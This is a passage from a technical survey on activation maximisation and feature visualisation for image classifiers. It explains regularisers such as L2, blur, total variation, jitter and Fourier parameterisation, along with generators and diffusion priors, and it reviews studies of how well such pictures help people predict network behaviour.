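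On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the ascent no longer settled on a single solution. The researchers suspected that larger patches vary too much for one simple pattern to describe a higher unit, and hoped that convolutional networks would do better. Zeiler and Fergus later objected that the method needs a carefully chosen starting image. The nine runs on small images count against this objection, but the result for 20 by 20 pixels supports it. Zeiler and Fergus also objected that the picture gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the unit's response the same.

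Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, applied the idea to a network with a billion connections. They trained it on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, again without labels, so they didn't know in advance which unit, if any, responded to faces. To find one, they measured how well each unit separated 13,026 pictures of faces from about 24,000 others. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, whereas always answering "no face" would have been right 64.8% of the time. They then searched for the image of norm 1 that maximised this unit's response, and the result looked like a face. They did the same for a unit that responded to cat faces and one that responded to human bodies. Because the search can get stuck at a local optimum, they also looked at the test images to which the face unit responded most strongly.

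### The method of 2013

In a classifier trained with labels, the last layer has one unit for each class, so there is no need to search for the right one. Simonyan and colleagues used this to apply the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For a class $c$, they looked for the image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

The second term is a regulariser, a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared pixel values. It replaces Erhan and colleagues' fixed norm. Doubling the contrast quadruples the penalty, so the contrast stops growing when any further increase would add more to the penalty than to the score. In the five-pixel strip, which had no penalty, the score kept rising by 0.8 at every step.

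They had trained the network on photographs from which they had subtracted the average training image. For this network, an image of zeros therefore stands for the average photograph. They started the ascent from zeros and added the average back at the end. In its simplest form, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a class $c$ and keep the network's weights fixed.
2. Set every value in the image $I$ to zero.
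3. Run a forward pass to compute the class score $S_c(I)$.
4. Run a backward pass to compute the input gradient $\nabla S_c(I)$.
5. Subtract the gradient of the penalty and take a step of size $\eta$: $\;I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\big(\nabla S_c(I) - 2\lambda I\big)$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the objective stops rising.
7. Add the average training image and display the result.

Simonyan and colleagues did not report $\lambda$, the step size or the number of steps. Recent studies use a fixed number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 steps in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used 8,192 in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* to make pictures of tissue types from a network that classifies microscope slides.

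In many descriptions, activation maximisation starts from noise. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) lists four steps, the first of which is to take an image with random pixel values. Erhan and colleagues' procedure and most later ones start this way, but the one in the 2013 paper does not.

### Class score or softmax probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the softmax probability because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. For the five-pixel strip, with scores of 4 for A and 3 for B, raising A's score to 5 increases A's probability from 0.73 to 0.88, but so does lowering B's score to 2. Ascent on the probability could therefore produce a picture that mainly lacks the features of B. With ImageNet, the ascent could lower the scores of 999 other classes.

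*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) offers another explanation for the poor pictures that people had obtained from the probability. Its gradient is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k\,\nabla S_k\Big)$$

so when $P_c$ is close to zero, the whole gradient is too. If a blank image gives 1,000 classes about the same probability, $P_c$ is about 0.001. The first steps are then around a thousand times shorter than they would be without this factor, while the penalty keeps its full strength. Taking the logarithm removes the factor:

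$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k\,\nabla S_k$$

At any given image, this gradient points in the same direction as $\nabla P_c$, and it involves the other classes just as much. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* got good results with it, which suggests that the other classes had not been the problem. This evidence is limited, because the paper's experiments used a separate network to generate the images, and such a network keeps them fairly realistic whatever the objective.

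In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) tried maximising an equivalent of the log probability, but it seemed no better than maximising the raw probability. Maximising the class score gave the best-looking pictures. So it is still unclear why the probability works poorly as an objective when one changes the pixels directly.

The class score also has a drawback, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Maximising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to produce a picture that also scores highly for "impala", because the two animals look alike. The impala score can even be the higher of the two. The picture then shows which features raise the hartebeest score, but not which features the network uses to distinguish hartebeests from impalas. The probability or its logarithm is in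 principle a better objective for showing that difference. The class score is still a common choice in practice, and Gustav and colleagues found that it gave the most coherent and recognisable pictures of tissue.

### The linear case

A linear score shows what the ascent would produce if the gradient never changed. Let the image have two pixels and the score be $w^{\top}x$ with $w = (3, 4)$. The objective is highest where its gradient, $w - 2\lambda x$, is zero, so the best image is

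$$x^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is (3, 4), and with $\lambda = 1$ it is (1.5, 2), the same picture at half the contrast. Limiting the norm to 1 instead of using a penalty makes the best image (0.6, 0.8), which has the same proportions. For a linear score, the class visualisation is therefore a picture of the weights. Erhan and colleagues noted that the same is true of a unit in the first layer.

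With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.1, each step changes the image to

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,(w - x) = 0.9\,x + 0.1\,w$$

so it covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the optimum. Starting from zero, the image after $n$ steps is $(1 - 0.9^n)\,w$, which is 65% of the optimum after ten steps. If the ascent starts from noise, each step also multiplies the noise by 0.9. Ten steps shrink it to 35% of its original size, and fifty steps to 0.5%. The table compares a start from zero with a start from the noise (2, −1).

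| Steps | From zero | From noise | From noise, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 10 | (1.95, 2.61) | (2.65, 2.26) | (5, 3) |
| 50 | (2.98, 3.98) | (2.99, 3.97) | (17, 19) |

Without the penalty, each step adds (0.3, 0.4), so after fifty steps the image is (15, 20) plus the original noise, (2, −1). The noise never fades and only becomes less noticeable as the rest of the image grows.

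Rescaling after every step, as Erhan and colleagues did, also removes noise, because it shrinks everything already in the image before the next step adds more of $w$. Suppose each step has size 0.1 and the image is then rescaled to norm 1. The starting image (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to $w$, so it is all noise. After ten steps, 3% of that noise is left.

### What changes in a deep network

In a linear model, nearly every start leads to the same picture if there is a penalty or a fixed norm. A deep network differs because its gradient depends on the image. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, wrote out the class gradient for a network like AlexNet. In the notation of the earlier sections it is

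$$\nabla S_c = J^{\top} M_5\,W_6^{\top} M_6\,W_7^{\top} M_7\,w_c$$

where $W_6$ and $W_7$ are the weights of the first two fully connected layers, $M_5$, $M_6$ and $M_7$ are ReLU masks, and $J$ is the derivative of the convolutional part of the network. Each step can change the masks, and with them the direction of the next step.

As long as the masks and pooling switches stay the same, the ascent moves towards $w/(2\lambda)$, where $w$ is the current gradient. If a unit switches on or off along the way, $w$ changes, and the ascent heads for a different image. It can come to rest where

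$$I = \frac{\nabla S_c(I)}{2\lambda}$$

Before the average photograph is added, such a picture is therefore proportional to its own input gradient. The ascent can also end at a point where a unit switches on or off, and there the equation need not hold. More than one image can satisfy the equation, and the starting image determines which one the ascent finds.

The four-pixel network has two such images for class $a$. Its score is

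$$S_a = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4)$$

and $\lambda$ is again 0.5. The pixel values are measured from the average, so they can be negative.

| Starting image | Units on | Final image | Score | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.6, 0.2) | Second only | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2) | Both | (2, 2, 1, −1) | 8 | 3 |

In the first run, the first unit is off, so its ReLU blocks the gradient and the first two pixels never change. The picture therefore leaves out the feature that counts most for class $a$. If the ascent started from an image of zeros, both units would be off, the gradient would be zero and the image would never change. A real network is unlikely to have this problem, because it has thousands of units and the constants added in its layers usually keep some of them on even for a blank image.

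### The effect of the starting image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, varied the starting image to produce different pictures of the same class. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups by their activations in one of the network's last layers. For each group, they averaged 15 typical photographs and began the ascent from this blurry average. They also smoothed the image during the ascent. For "bell pepper", the results included a single red pepper, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", some starting images produced rows of seats and others the front of the building.

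Nguyen and colleagues also started from blends of two photographs from different groups. The ascent usually drifted towards one of the two groups instead of mixing them, as one would expect if each group had its own local optimum. But the starting image did not always decide the outcome. From a photograph of a stuffed pepper, the ascent produced what looked like a whole pepper. They suggested that the network might never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers might be so common in the training images that many starting images lead to them. For one unit in a hidden layer, an average image of a white photocopier and one of a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

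Starting from different random images usually makes much less difference, according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues. One reason, seen in the linear case, is that a penalty gradually removes the starting noise. Another possible reason is that all noise images activate similar sets of units in the network, whereas photographs of peppers and of theatres activate different ones.

The starting image can also affect the colours. Wei and colleagues used gradient descent, the counterpart of gradient ascent, to reconstruct a photograph from its features at the last convolutional layer. They started from a copy with its red, green and blue channels swapped. The results had very different colours from the original, yet their features differed from the original's by less than 1%. They concluded that the network responds only weakly to broad areas of colour. Gradient ascent on a class score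 should therefore do little to correct unnatural colours, which may explain why the 2013 class visualisations have them.

### What the first pictures showed

Simonyan and colleagues produced pictures that contained recognisable parts of objects, repeated and overlapping, but not whole scenes. They noted that a single picture captured different aspects of a class's appearance. Nguyen and colleagues later described such pictures as containing, for example, several ostrich heads without bodies.

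The objective helps explain the repetition. Suppose drawing one ostrich head raises the score by 6 and the penalty by 3, so the objective rises by 3. If the network adds up evidence from different places, a second head elsewhere raises the objective by about 3 more. Max pooling doesn't prevent this, because it only compares responses that are close together. The penalty is calculated separately for each pixel, so it can't favour one complete ostrich over several heads. A single step of the ascent can strengthen existing heads and begin new ones.

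Different aspects of a class overlap in the picture for a similar reason. Photographs of one class can show very different things, and the ascent can use any of them to raise the score. Wei and colleagues tested this by restricting which units the ascent could use. They also matched small patches of the picture to real photographs to get natural colours. When they allowed only units that respond to a certain part of the image, the class "monastery" produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, while "terrier" produced dog heads everywhere. When they allowed only the units that were active for one group of training photographs, the picture showed mainly that group's style, such as its angle or colour. In their view, the 2013 pictures mixed the styles because every unit could contribute.

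Parts still repeat in some recent class visualisations, even with newer regularisers. Zhu and Cangelosi got pictures of many ladybirds or butterflies from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, while pictures from a vision transformer were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi took the repetition as a sign that MobileNet relies heavily on local features. That may be true, but repetition alone is weak evidence for it, because a network that also recognises whole animals could give ten ladybirds a higher score than one.

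## Why plain ascent gives unrecognisable images and which constraints help

The class visualisations of 2013 had odd colours and repeated parts, but people could make out some of the objects. Without any constraint, gradient ascent usually produces an image that looks like coloured noise, yet the network assigns it to the chosen class with near certainty.

### High scores far from any photograph

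Training fits a network's scores to photographs but does not constrain them on other images. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) call such networks "unspecified" outside natural images.

In the earlier example, two pixels are equal in every real image, so linear models with weights (1, 1) and (10, −8) score each real image identically. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, ascent on the model (10, −8) ends at the image (10, −8), which scores 164. An image of the same norm with two equal pixels, about (9.1, 9.1), scores only 18. Nearly all of the 164 comes from the difference between the two pixels, which is zero in every real image.

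In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images with high softmax probabilities. They used a version of AlexNet and a small network with a 0.94% error rate on handwritten digits. They had hoped the images would be recognisable.

Most of the images came from an evolutionary search, which doesn't use the gradient. The search keeps the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. If the network gives the altered image a higher probability for some class than that class's current best, the altered image replaces the current best. One version of the search altered individual pixels, starting from random noise. Another version altered a separate small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position. This favours symmetrical and repeating patterns.

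Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the softmax probability. They started from the average training image plus slight noise and stopped when the probability reached 99.99%.

| Network | Search method | Probability of the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Evolution of pixels | Median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| Digits | Evolution of patterns | Median 99.99% after 200 generations |
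| AlexNet | Evolution of pixels | Median 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but at least 99% for 45 classes |
| AlexNet | Evolution of patterns | Median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
| AlexNet | Gradient ascent | 99.99% |

Most of these images were unrecognisable, but the evolved patterns were not arbitrary. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the class probability, which supports the idea that ascent repeats parts because extra copies raise the score. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random initial weights also each gave about 64% of the other's patterns the same label. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the figure was about a fifth.

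Nguyen and colleagues' explanation was that a classifier must learn to separate the classes, which doesn't require learning what a whole starfish looks like. The set of images it assigns to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the set of starfish photographs. AlexNet also has no class for "none of these", so the softmax always divides all the probability among the 1,000 classes.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" tested retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. For AlexNet, the median probability of newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, partly because the retrained network had learned to recognise the patterns' style. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of small network as the patterns, into the new class. For the digit network, new fooling images still reached a probability of 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining.

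### How the steps add up to grain

Each step of the ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to the image, including the gradient's grain. Grain from pooling and strided convolutions builds up because it partly follows a fixed grid, whereas much of it would cancel if it changed at random from one step to the next. In the earlier example of a strided convolution, the gradient was 1 at three pixels of every 2×2 block and −1 at the fourth, whatever the image. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the three pixels have each moved by +10 and the fourth by −10. Random grain of the same size would have moved each pixel by only about 1. *Feature Visualization* names strides and pooling as an important source of the patterns, but adds that the patterns' cause isn't fully understood.

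Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggest another reason plain ascent gives unrecognisable images. In photographs, gradual changes in brightness are much stronger than changes from one pixel to the next, so first-layer filters that detect gradual changes tend to respond more strongly. In networks like AlexNet, the average response was 90 for the five edge filters with the lowest spatial frequencies and 5.4 for the five with the highest. For both kinds of filter to influence the next layer equally, the weak responses need weights about 17 times as large. The backward pass uses the same weights, so it would send a correspondingly larger gradient to the filters for fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative and didn't measure the weights.

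*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that unconstrained ascent also often produces high-frequency artefacts when it maximises a direction in a hidden layer instead of a class score.

### Decay, blur and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues applied a corrective operation $r$ after each step:

$$x \leftarrow r\big(x + \eta\,\nabla_x S_c(x)\big)$$

They tried four such operations. The mildest is decay, which multiplies every pixel value by $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is a small number. It has nearly the same effect as the L2 penalty and stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. But it shrinks smooth areas and grain by the same factor, so it doesn't make the image smoother. The L2 penalty had the same limitation in the two-pixel example, where it produced the image (10, −8).

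Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. With the weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), a strip that alternates between 0 and 1 becomes a uniform 1/2, so the grain disappears, but the edge in (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) also softens into the ramp (0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1). Repeated blurring compounds these losses. Suppose each gradient step adds 1 to the strength of a slow wave and a fast wave, and each blur keeps 99% of the slow one and 50% of the fast one. Their strengths then settle at 99 and 1. Blurring therefore produces soft, rounded shapes even if the network responds to sharp ones.

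The remaining two operations set some pixels to zero, which here means the colour of the average photograph. One clips the pixels with the smallest values. The other clips the pixels that contribute least to the score, with each contribution estimated by multiplying the gradient by the pixel value in each colour channel and adding the three products. Both remove faint patterns around the main object, but they can also make an object look isolated when the network relies on its surroundings.

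Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles.

| Decay per step | Blur every four steps | Pixels set to zero | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Width 0.5 | Smallest 50% | A few important regions |
| 30% | None | Smallest 20% | Fine detail |
| 0.01% | Width 1 | None | Smooth shapes |
| None | Width 0.5 | 90% with the least contribution | Mostly empty |

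They used the third combination for most of their pictures and reported that one could nearly always guess the class from a set of them. This was their own judgement. They had also chosen the settings by looking at the results, so the pictures partly reflect their own knowledge of what each class looks like.

### Total variation and jitter

Total variation, which Herdt and colleagues used to measure noise in saliency maps, can also serve as a penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the form

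$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column. The exponent $\beta$ determines how the penalty treats edges. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 4 along a row. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 4 whether the rise takes one pixel or four, so sharp edges cost no more than gradual ones. With $\beta = 2$, the sharp edge costs 16 and the gradual one 4.

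When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from the responses in one of AlexNet's layers, a total variation penalty with $\beta = 1$ left isolated bright spikes. The penalty for a spike is small because the sharp change around a single pixel has a short boundary. With $\beta = 1.5$ or 2 the spikes disappeared, but the picture was blurrier. Total variation also favours flat patches of colour, so a smooth patch in the final image may come from the penalty.

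They also limited the range of pixel values. A hard limit alone left many pixels stuck at the extreme, so they added a penalty that rises steeply as values grow.

Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels in a random direction before each step. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced it in 2015 in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. It reduces grain that follows the network's grid, because the grid falls on different pixels at each step. In the strided example, random shifts of zero or one pixel in each direction give each pixel a gradient of 1 in three steps out of four, on average, and −1 in the rest. After 100 steps every pixel has moved by about +5, give or take 0.9, instead of +10 or −10.

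Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper shapes in a picture for AlexNet's "tree frog" class. But in 2016, Nguyen and colleagues found that on a similar network, images made with total variation alone looked just as good as those made with total variation and jitter. Both groups judged by eye. Jitter also doesn't prevent repetition, since an image with several frog heads still scores highly when shifted by a few pixels.

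### Random transformations and optimisation in Fourier space

*Feature Visualization* extended jitter to other transformations. The ascent then maximises the average score over random transformations $\tau$ of the image:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big]$$

At each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern of one-pixel stripes turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so it can't keep a high score under such changes, while stripes 50 pixels wide hardly change. The constraint therefore also works against fine textures that the network uses, if their exact position or angle matters.

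They also changed the quantities that the ascent adjusts. Instead of pixel values, these were the strengths of the waves that make up the image:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $z$ holds the adjustable numbers, and $w$ multiplies each by a fixed weight that is larger for slow waves. With plain gradient steps, each weight is applied twice, once in the gradient with respect to $z$ and again when $z$ is converted to an image. If a slow wave has a weight of 1 and a fast one a weight of 0.1, the same pixel gradient moves the fast wave a hundredth as far as the slow one.

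This adjustment makes fine detail slower to form but, unlike a penalty, doesn't change which image has the highest score. Grain can therefore still appear if the gradient consistently points towards it. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method merely speeds up the ascent or also leads it to a different local optimum. A similar adjustment accounts for how colours vary together in the training photographs, so natural-looking colours come partly from the method.

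These constraints are still in use. *Probing the Probes* applies random transformations, following *Feature Visualization*, and *SALVE* (2025) combines them with the L2 penalty and total variation to visualise features inside a network.

On large recent networks, however, the constraints are often not enough. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the Fourier method to every class of a vision transformer. On average, the pictures had far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. The researchers didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG, and adding more transformations didn't solve the problem.

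### Statistics taken from photographs

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, sets the strength of every wave in advance. It fixes these magnitudes, $r$, at their average over real photographs and lets the ascent change only the phases $\varphi$, the positions of the crests:

$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})))\big]$$

The grain therefore can't grow, however many steps one takes. The method needs only two random transformations, added noise and cropping.

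To test MACO, Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 ImageNet classes with each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. The other classifiers gave the intended label to 48–97% of the MACO pictures and 20–64% of those from the Fourier method, depending on the pair of networks. MACO pictures were also closer to real photographs by two measures. One, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the features of two sets of images, and it improved by only 2% for one network.

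MACO gives every class's image the same overall amount of fine and coarse detail, so an image for "zebra" can't have more energy at the frequency of the stripes than one for "lakeside". Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images may need to depart from the natural spectrum to show what a network has learned, including misleading cues.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, adjusted the image so that its responses inside the network became similar to those of real photographs of the class, instead of maximising the score. For each feature map in a few layers, their method sorts the image's responses by size, then sorts the responses to each reference photograph and averages those sorted lists. It changes the image to reduce the squared difference between its list and the average.

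Sorting a feature map's responses discards their positions but keeps the number of times each value occurs. Suppose a feature map that detects heads has the responses (0, 0, 5, 0) for a photograph with one head. An image with one head elsewhere, (5, 0, 0, 0), has the same sorted responses, so the difference is zero. An image with four heads, (5, 5, 5, 5), has a mean squared difference of 18.75. The constraint therefore penalises repeated heads, which raise the class score.

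The table shows how often the network that produced the pictures labelled them correctly, and how often CLIP did. CLIP is a separate network that matches images with text. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

| Method | ResNet50, own label | ResNet50, CLIP label | Vision transformer, own label | Vision transformer, CLIP label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
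| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

The low figures for MACO are surprising, since it maximises the class score and did much better in Fel and colleagues' test. However, raising one class's score can raise another's even more, and Görgün and colleagues found irrelevant features in the pictures that misled the network. Görgün and colleagues also used smaller images and different networks from Fel and colleagues, so MACO's success seems to depend heavily on the set-up. DeepInversion's results show that even when the network used to generate the pictures always labels them correctly, another network may not recognise them.

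In a study with 58 people, descriptions of VITAL pictures were closer to the class name than descriptions of the other methods' pictures. But the references are photographs of the class, so the picture can include anything common in them. If most photographs of boats show water, the picture will tend to show it too, whether or not the network uses water to recognise boats.

Görgün and colleagues address this by weighting each response by its relevance to the unit under study, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They use the weighting mainly for units in hidden layers. The image then depends on the quality of the relevance scores, and Sixt and colleagues had shown that some versions of LRP give nearly the same scores whichever class is being explained.

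### Generators, robust networks and diffusion models

A generator is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used one for activation maximisation. The ascent adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$\max_z\; S_c(G(z)), \qquad \nabla_z S_c = J_G^{\top}\,\nabla_x S_c$$

where $J_G$ holds the derivatives of the generator's pixels with respect to $z$. Any part of the input gradient that the generator can't draw disappears in the multiplication. If it can draw only images with two equal pixels, $G(z) = (z, z)$, then the gradient (10, −8) becomes 10 − 8 = 2. According to *Feature Visualization*, learned priors of this kind give the most photorealistic pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from the prior.

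Training the classifier adversarially can also give more natural pictures. Santurkar and colleagues (2019) synthesised images with a single classifier trained this way. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns are less common in pictures made from such networks. The details come from the classifier itself, since no second network generates the image. But these pictures, like the classifier's saliency maps, are poor evidence about an ordinary network, which uses different features.

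Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe all regularisers as assumptions about which images are likely. Maximising $S(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $S$ is the response under study, is the same as finding the peak of

$$e^{-\lambda R(x)}\,e^{S(x)}$$

so the penalty $R$ acts like a probability distribution over images, proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. With total variation, flat patches count as likely. Even with an accurate distribution, the peak can be misleading. For noise with independent, normally distributed pixel values, the single most likely image is uniform grey, though practically no sample of noise looks like that.

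Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples instead of looking for a peak. They start from the distribution $p(x)$ of natural images and give more weight to those with a strong response:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta S(x)}$$

Of all distributions with the same average response, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight given to the response. The table shows an invented example with $\beta = 3$.

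| Image | Share of natural images | Response | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 90% | 0 | 13% |
| Weak example | 9% | 1 | 27% |
| Strong example | 1% | 2 | 60% |
| Noise pattern | 0.00000001% | 5 | 0.005% |

Plain ascent would choose the noise pattern, which has the strongest response. Sampling almost never produces it.

Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image by removing a little of the noise at a time. At each step, the method estimates the finished image and shifts that estimate along the gradient of the response. They tested it on 100 features inside DINOv3, a large image network, and not on class scores. They adjusted each method to reach a similar response, about 16. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the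 new method and 1.92 for MACO. The new method also did better on an automatic measure of image quality, at 0.58 against 0.42.

Pictures that look natural and have a clear subject score well on these measures, and a diffusion model is good at producing such pictures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Sampling also takes more time and memory than ordinary ascent.

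### Several kinds of example in one picture

Plain ascent can blend several kinds of example into one image, because maximising the class score doesn't restrict the image to one kind. Suppose the two hidden units of the four-pixel network represent the inside and the outside of a theatre. The ascent that started with both units on strengthened both patterns, while the one that started with only the second unit on produced only one. In a larger image, different areas can also develop towards different kinds of example.

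The multifaceted method of Nguyen and colleagues (2016), which produced the different bell peppers, chooses one kind by starting from an average of similar photographs. To find similar photographs, it takes each one's 4,096 responses in the layer before the class scores, reduces them to a point on a plane, and divides the points into ten clusters. Averaging the 15 photographs nearest the centre of a cluster worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. The ten resulting pictures for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. The network gave some of the produce pictures a higher score for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". The training photographs are ambiguous in the same way, since some labelled "grocery store" show only fruit.

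Nguyen and colleagues found the colours more natural and the scenes more coherent than in earlier methods. Some of this probably comes from the averages. An average of outdoor photographs may already have blue at the top and green at the bottom, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the ascent would do little to change such broad areas of colour. Researchers also choose the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures don't show that the network distinguishes ten kinds.

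They also tried to reduce repeated parts by starting with strong smoothing, which tends to give one blurry object in the middle, and then refining the centre more than the edges. A single central object is therefore partly a product of the method.

*Feature Visualization* describes a way to get variety without choosing starting images, which is to make several pictures at once and add a term to the objective that penalises similarity between them. For a unit that had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. This penalty can also add unrelated details to the pictures.

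### Natural appearance and evidence about the network

A stronger prior makes it less certain that a visible detail comes from the network under study. The table shows this with the images that three models produce under different constraints, although the models give identical scores to real images with two equal pixels. All rows include the L2 penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, and the smoothness penalty is $\mu(x_1 - x_2)^2$.

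| Constraint | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (10, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty only | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (10, −8) |
| Smoothness, $\mu = 1$ | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | (2.8, −0.8) |
| Smoothness, $\mu = 10$ | (1, 1) | (1.02, 0.98) | (1.22, 0.78) |
| Generator of equal pixels | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

With only the L2 penalty, each picture shows its model's weights exactly, but two of the three look unnatural. With the generator, all the pictures look natural, but they no longer show how the models differ. The generator is enough for studying how the models treat photographs, because they behave identically on photographs, but the unnatural picture is needed to see how an attacker could mislead the model (10, −8).

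Another problem is that real generators can add details that don't affect the network's score. For example, a generator that always draws grass under a dog will do so even if the grass doesn't change the score.

We can't judge which details of a picture to trust by how strongly the network responds. Zhou and colleagues showed this by adding a second objective to their sampler, a measure of how well the picture matched a fixed text prompt. When they raised this measure from 4 to 41, the pictures changed completely in subject, but the response of the feature under study stayed between 16 and 18.

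A weak prior produces less attractive pictures, but makes it easier to tell where their content came from. Yosinski and colleagues produced pictures of beetles with structure extending over more than 100 pixels. Since decay and a narrow blur contain no information about a beetle's shape, the researchers concluded that the network had learned some of that shape, and not just local textures.

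## What class visualisations tell people about a network

Synthesised images can look natural because of the image prior, so a better test than their appearance is whether they help people predict how the network will respond to new inputs. The main experiments of this kind, published between 2020 and 2023, used images synthesised for units in hidden layers rather than for classes.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

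In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding of Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one feature map in a hidden layer and nine that activated it as little as possible. They also saw two new photographs, one that activated the feature map strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and a control condition had no reference images.

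Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to half the time with no reference images. With photographs they were also more confident and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was about the same for feature maps picked for their clear visualisations as for randomly chosen ones. Fewer reference images made the task harder. With a single strongly activating image, people were right about 65% of the time if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph.

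The synthetic images were therefore informative, but ordinary photographs were more informative. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because participants also had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. This is reasonable, but participants can do the task without knowing which part of a photograph matters. If a feature map responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will show whole faces, and a participant can succeed by looking for a dog.

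People would hardly need reference images to do the task for a class unit, since anyone who knows that the unit stands for "ostrich" can pick the photograph with the ostrich. It is more useful to know which parts of the photograph raise the class score and whether those parts belong to the ostrich.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

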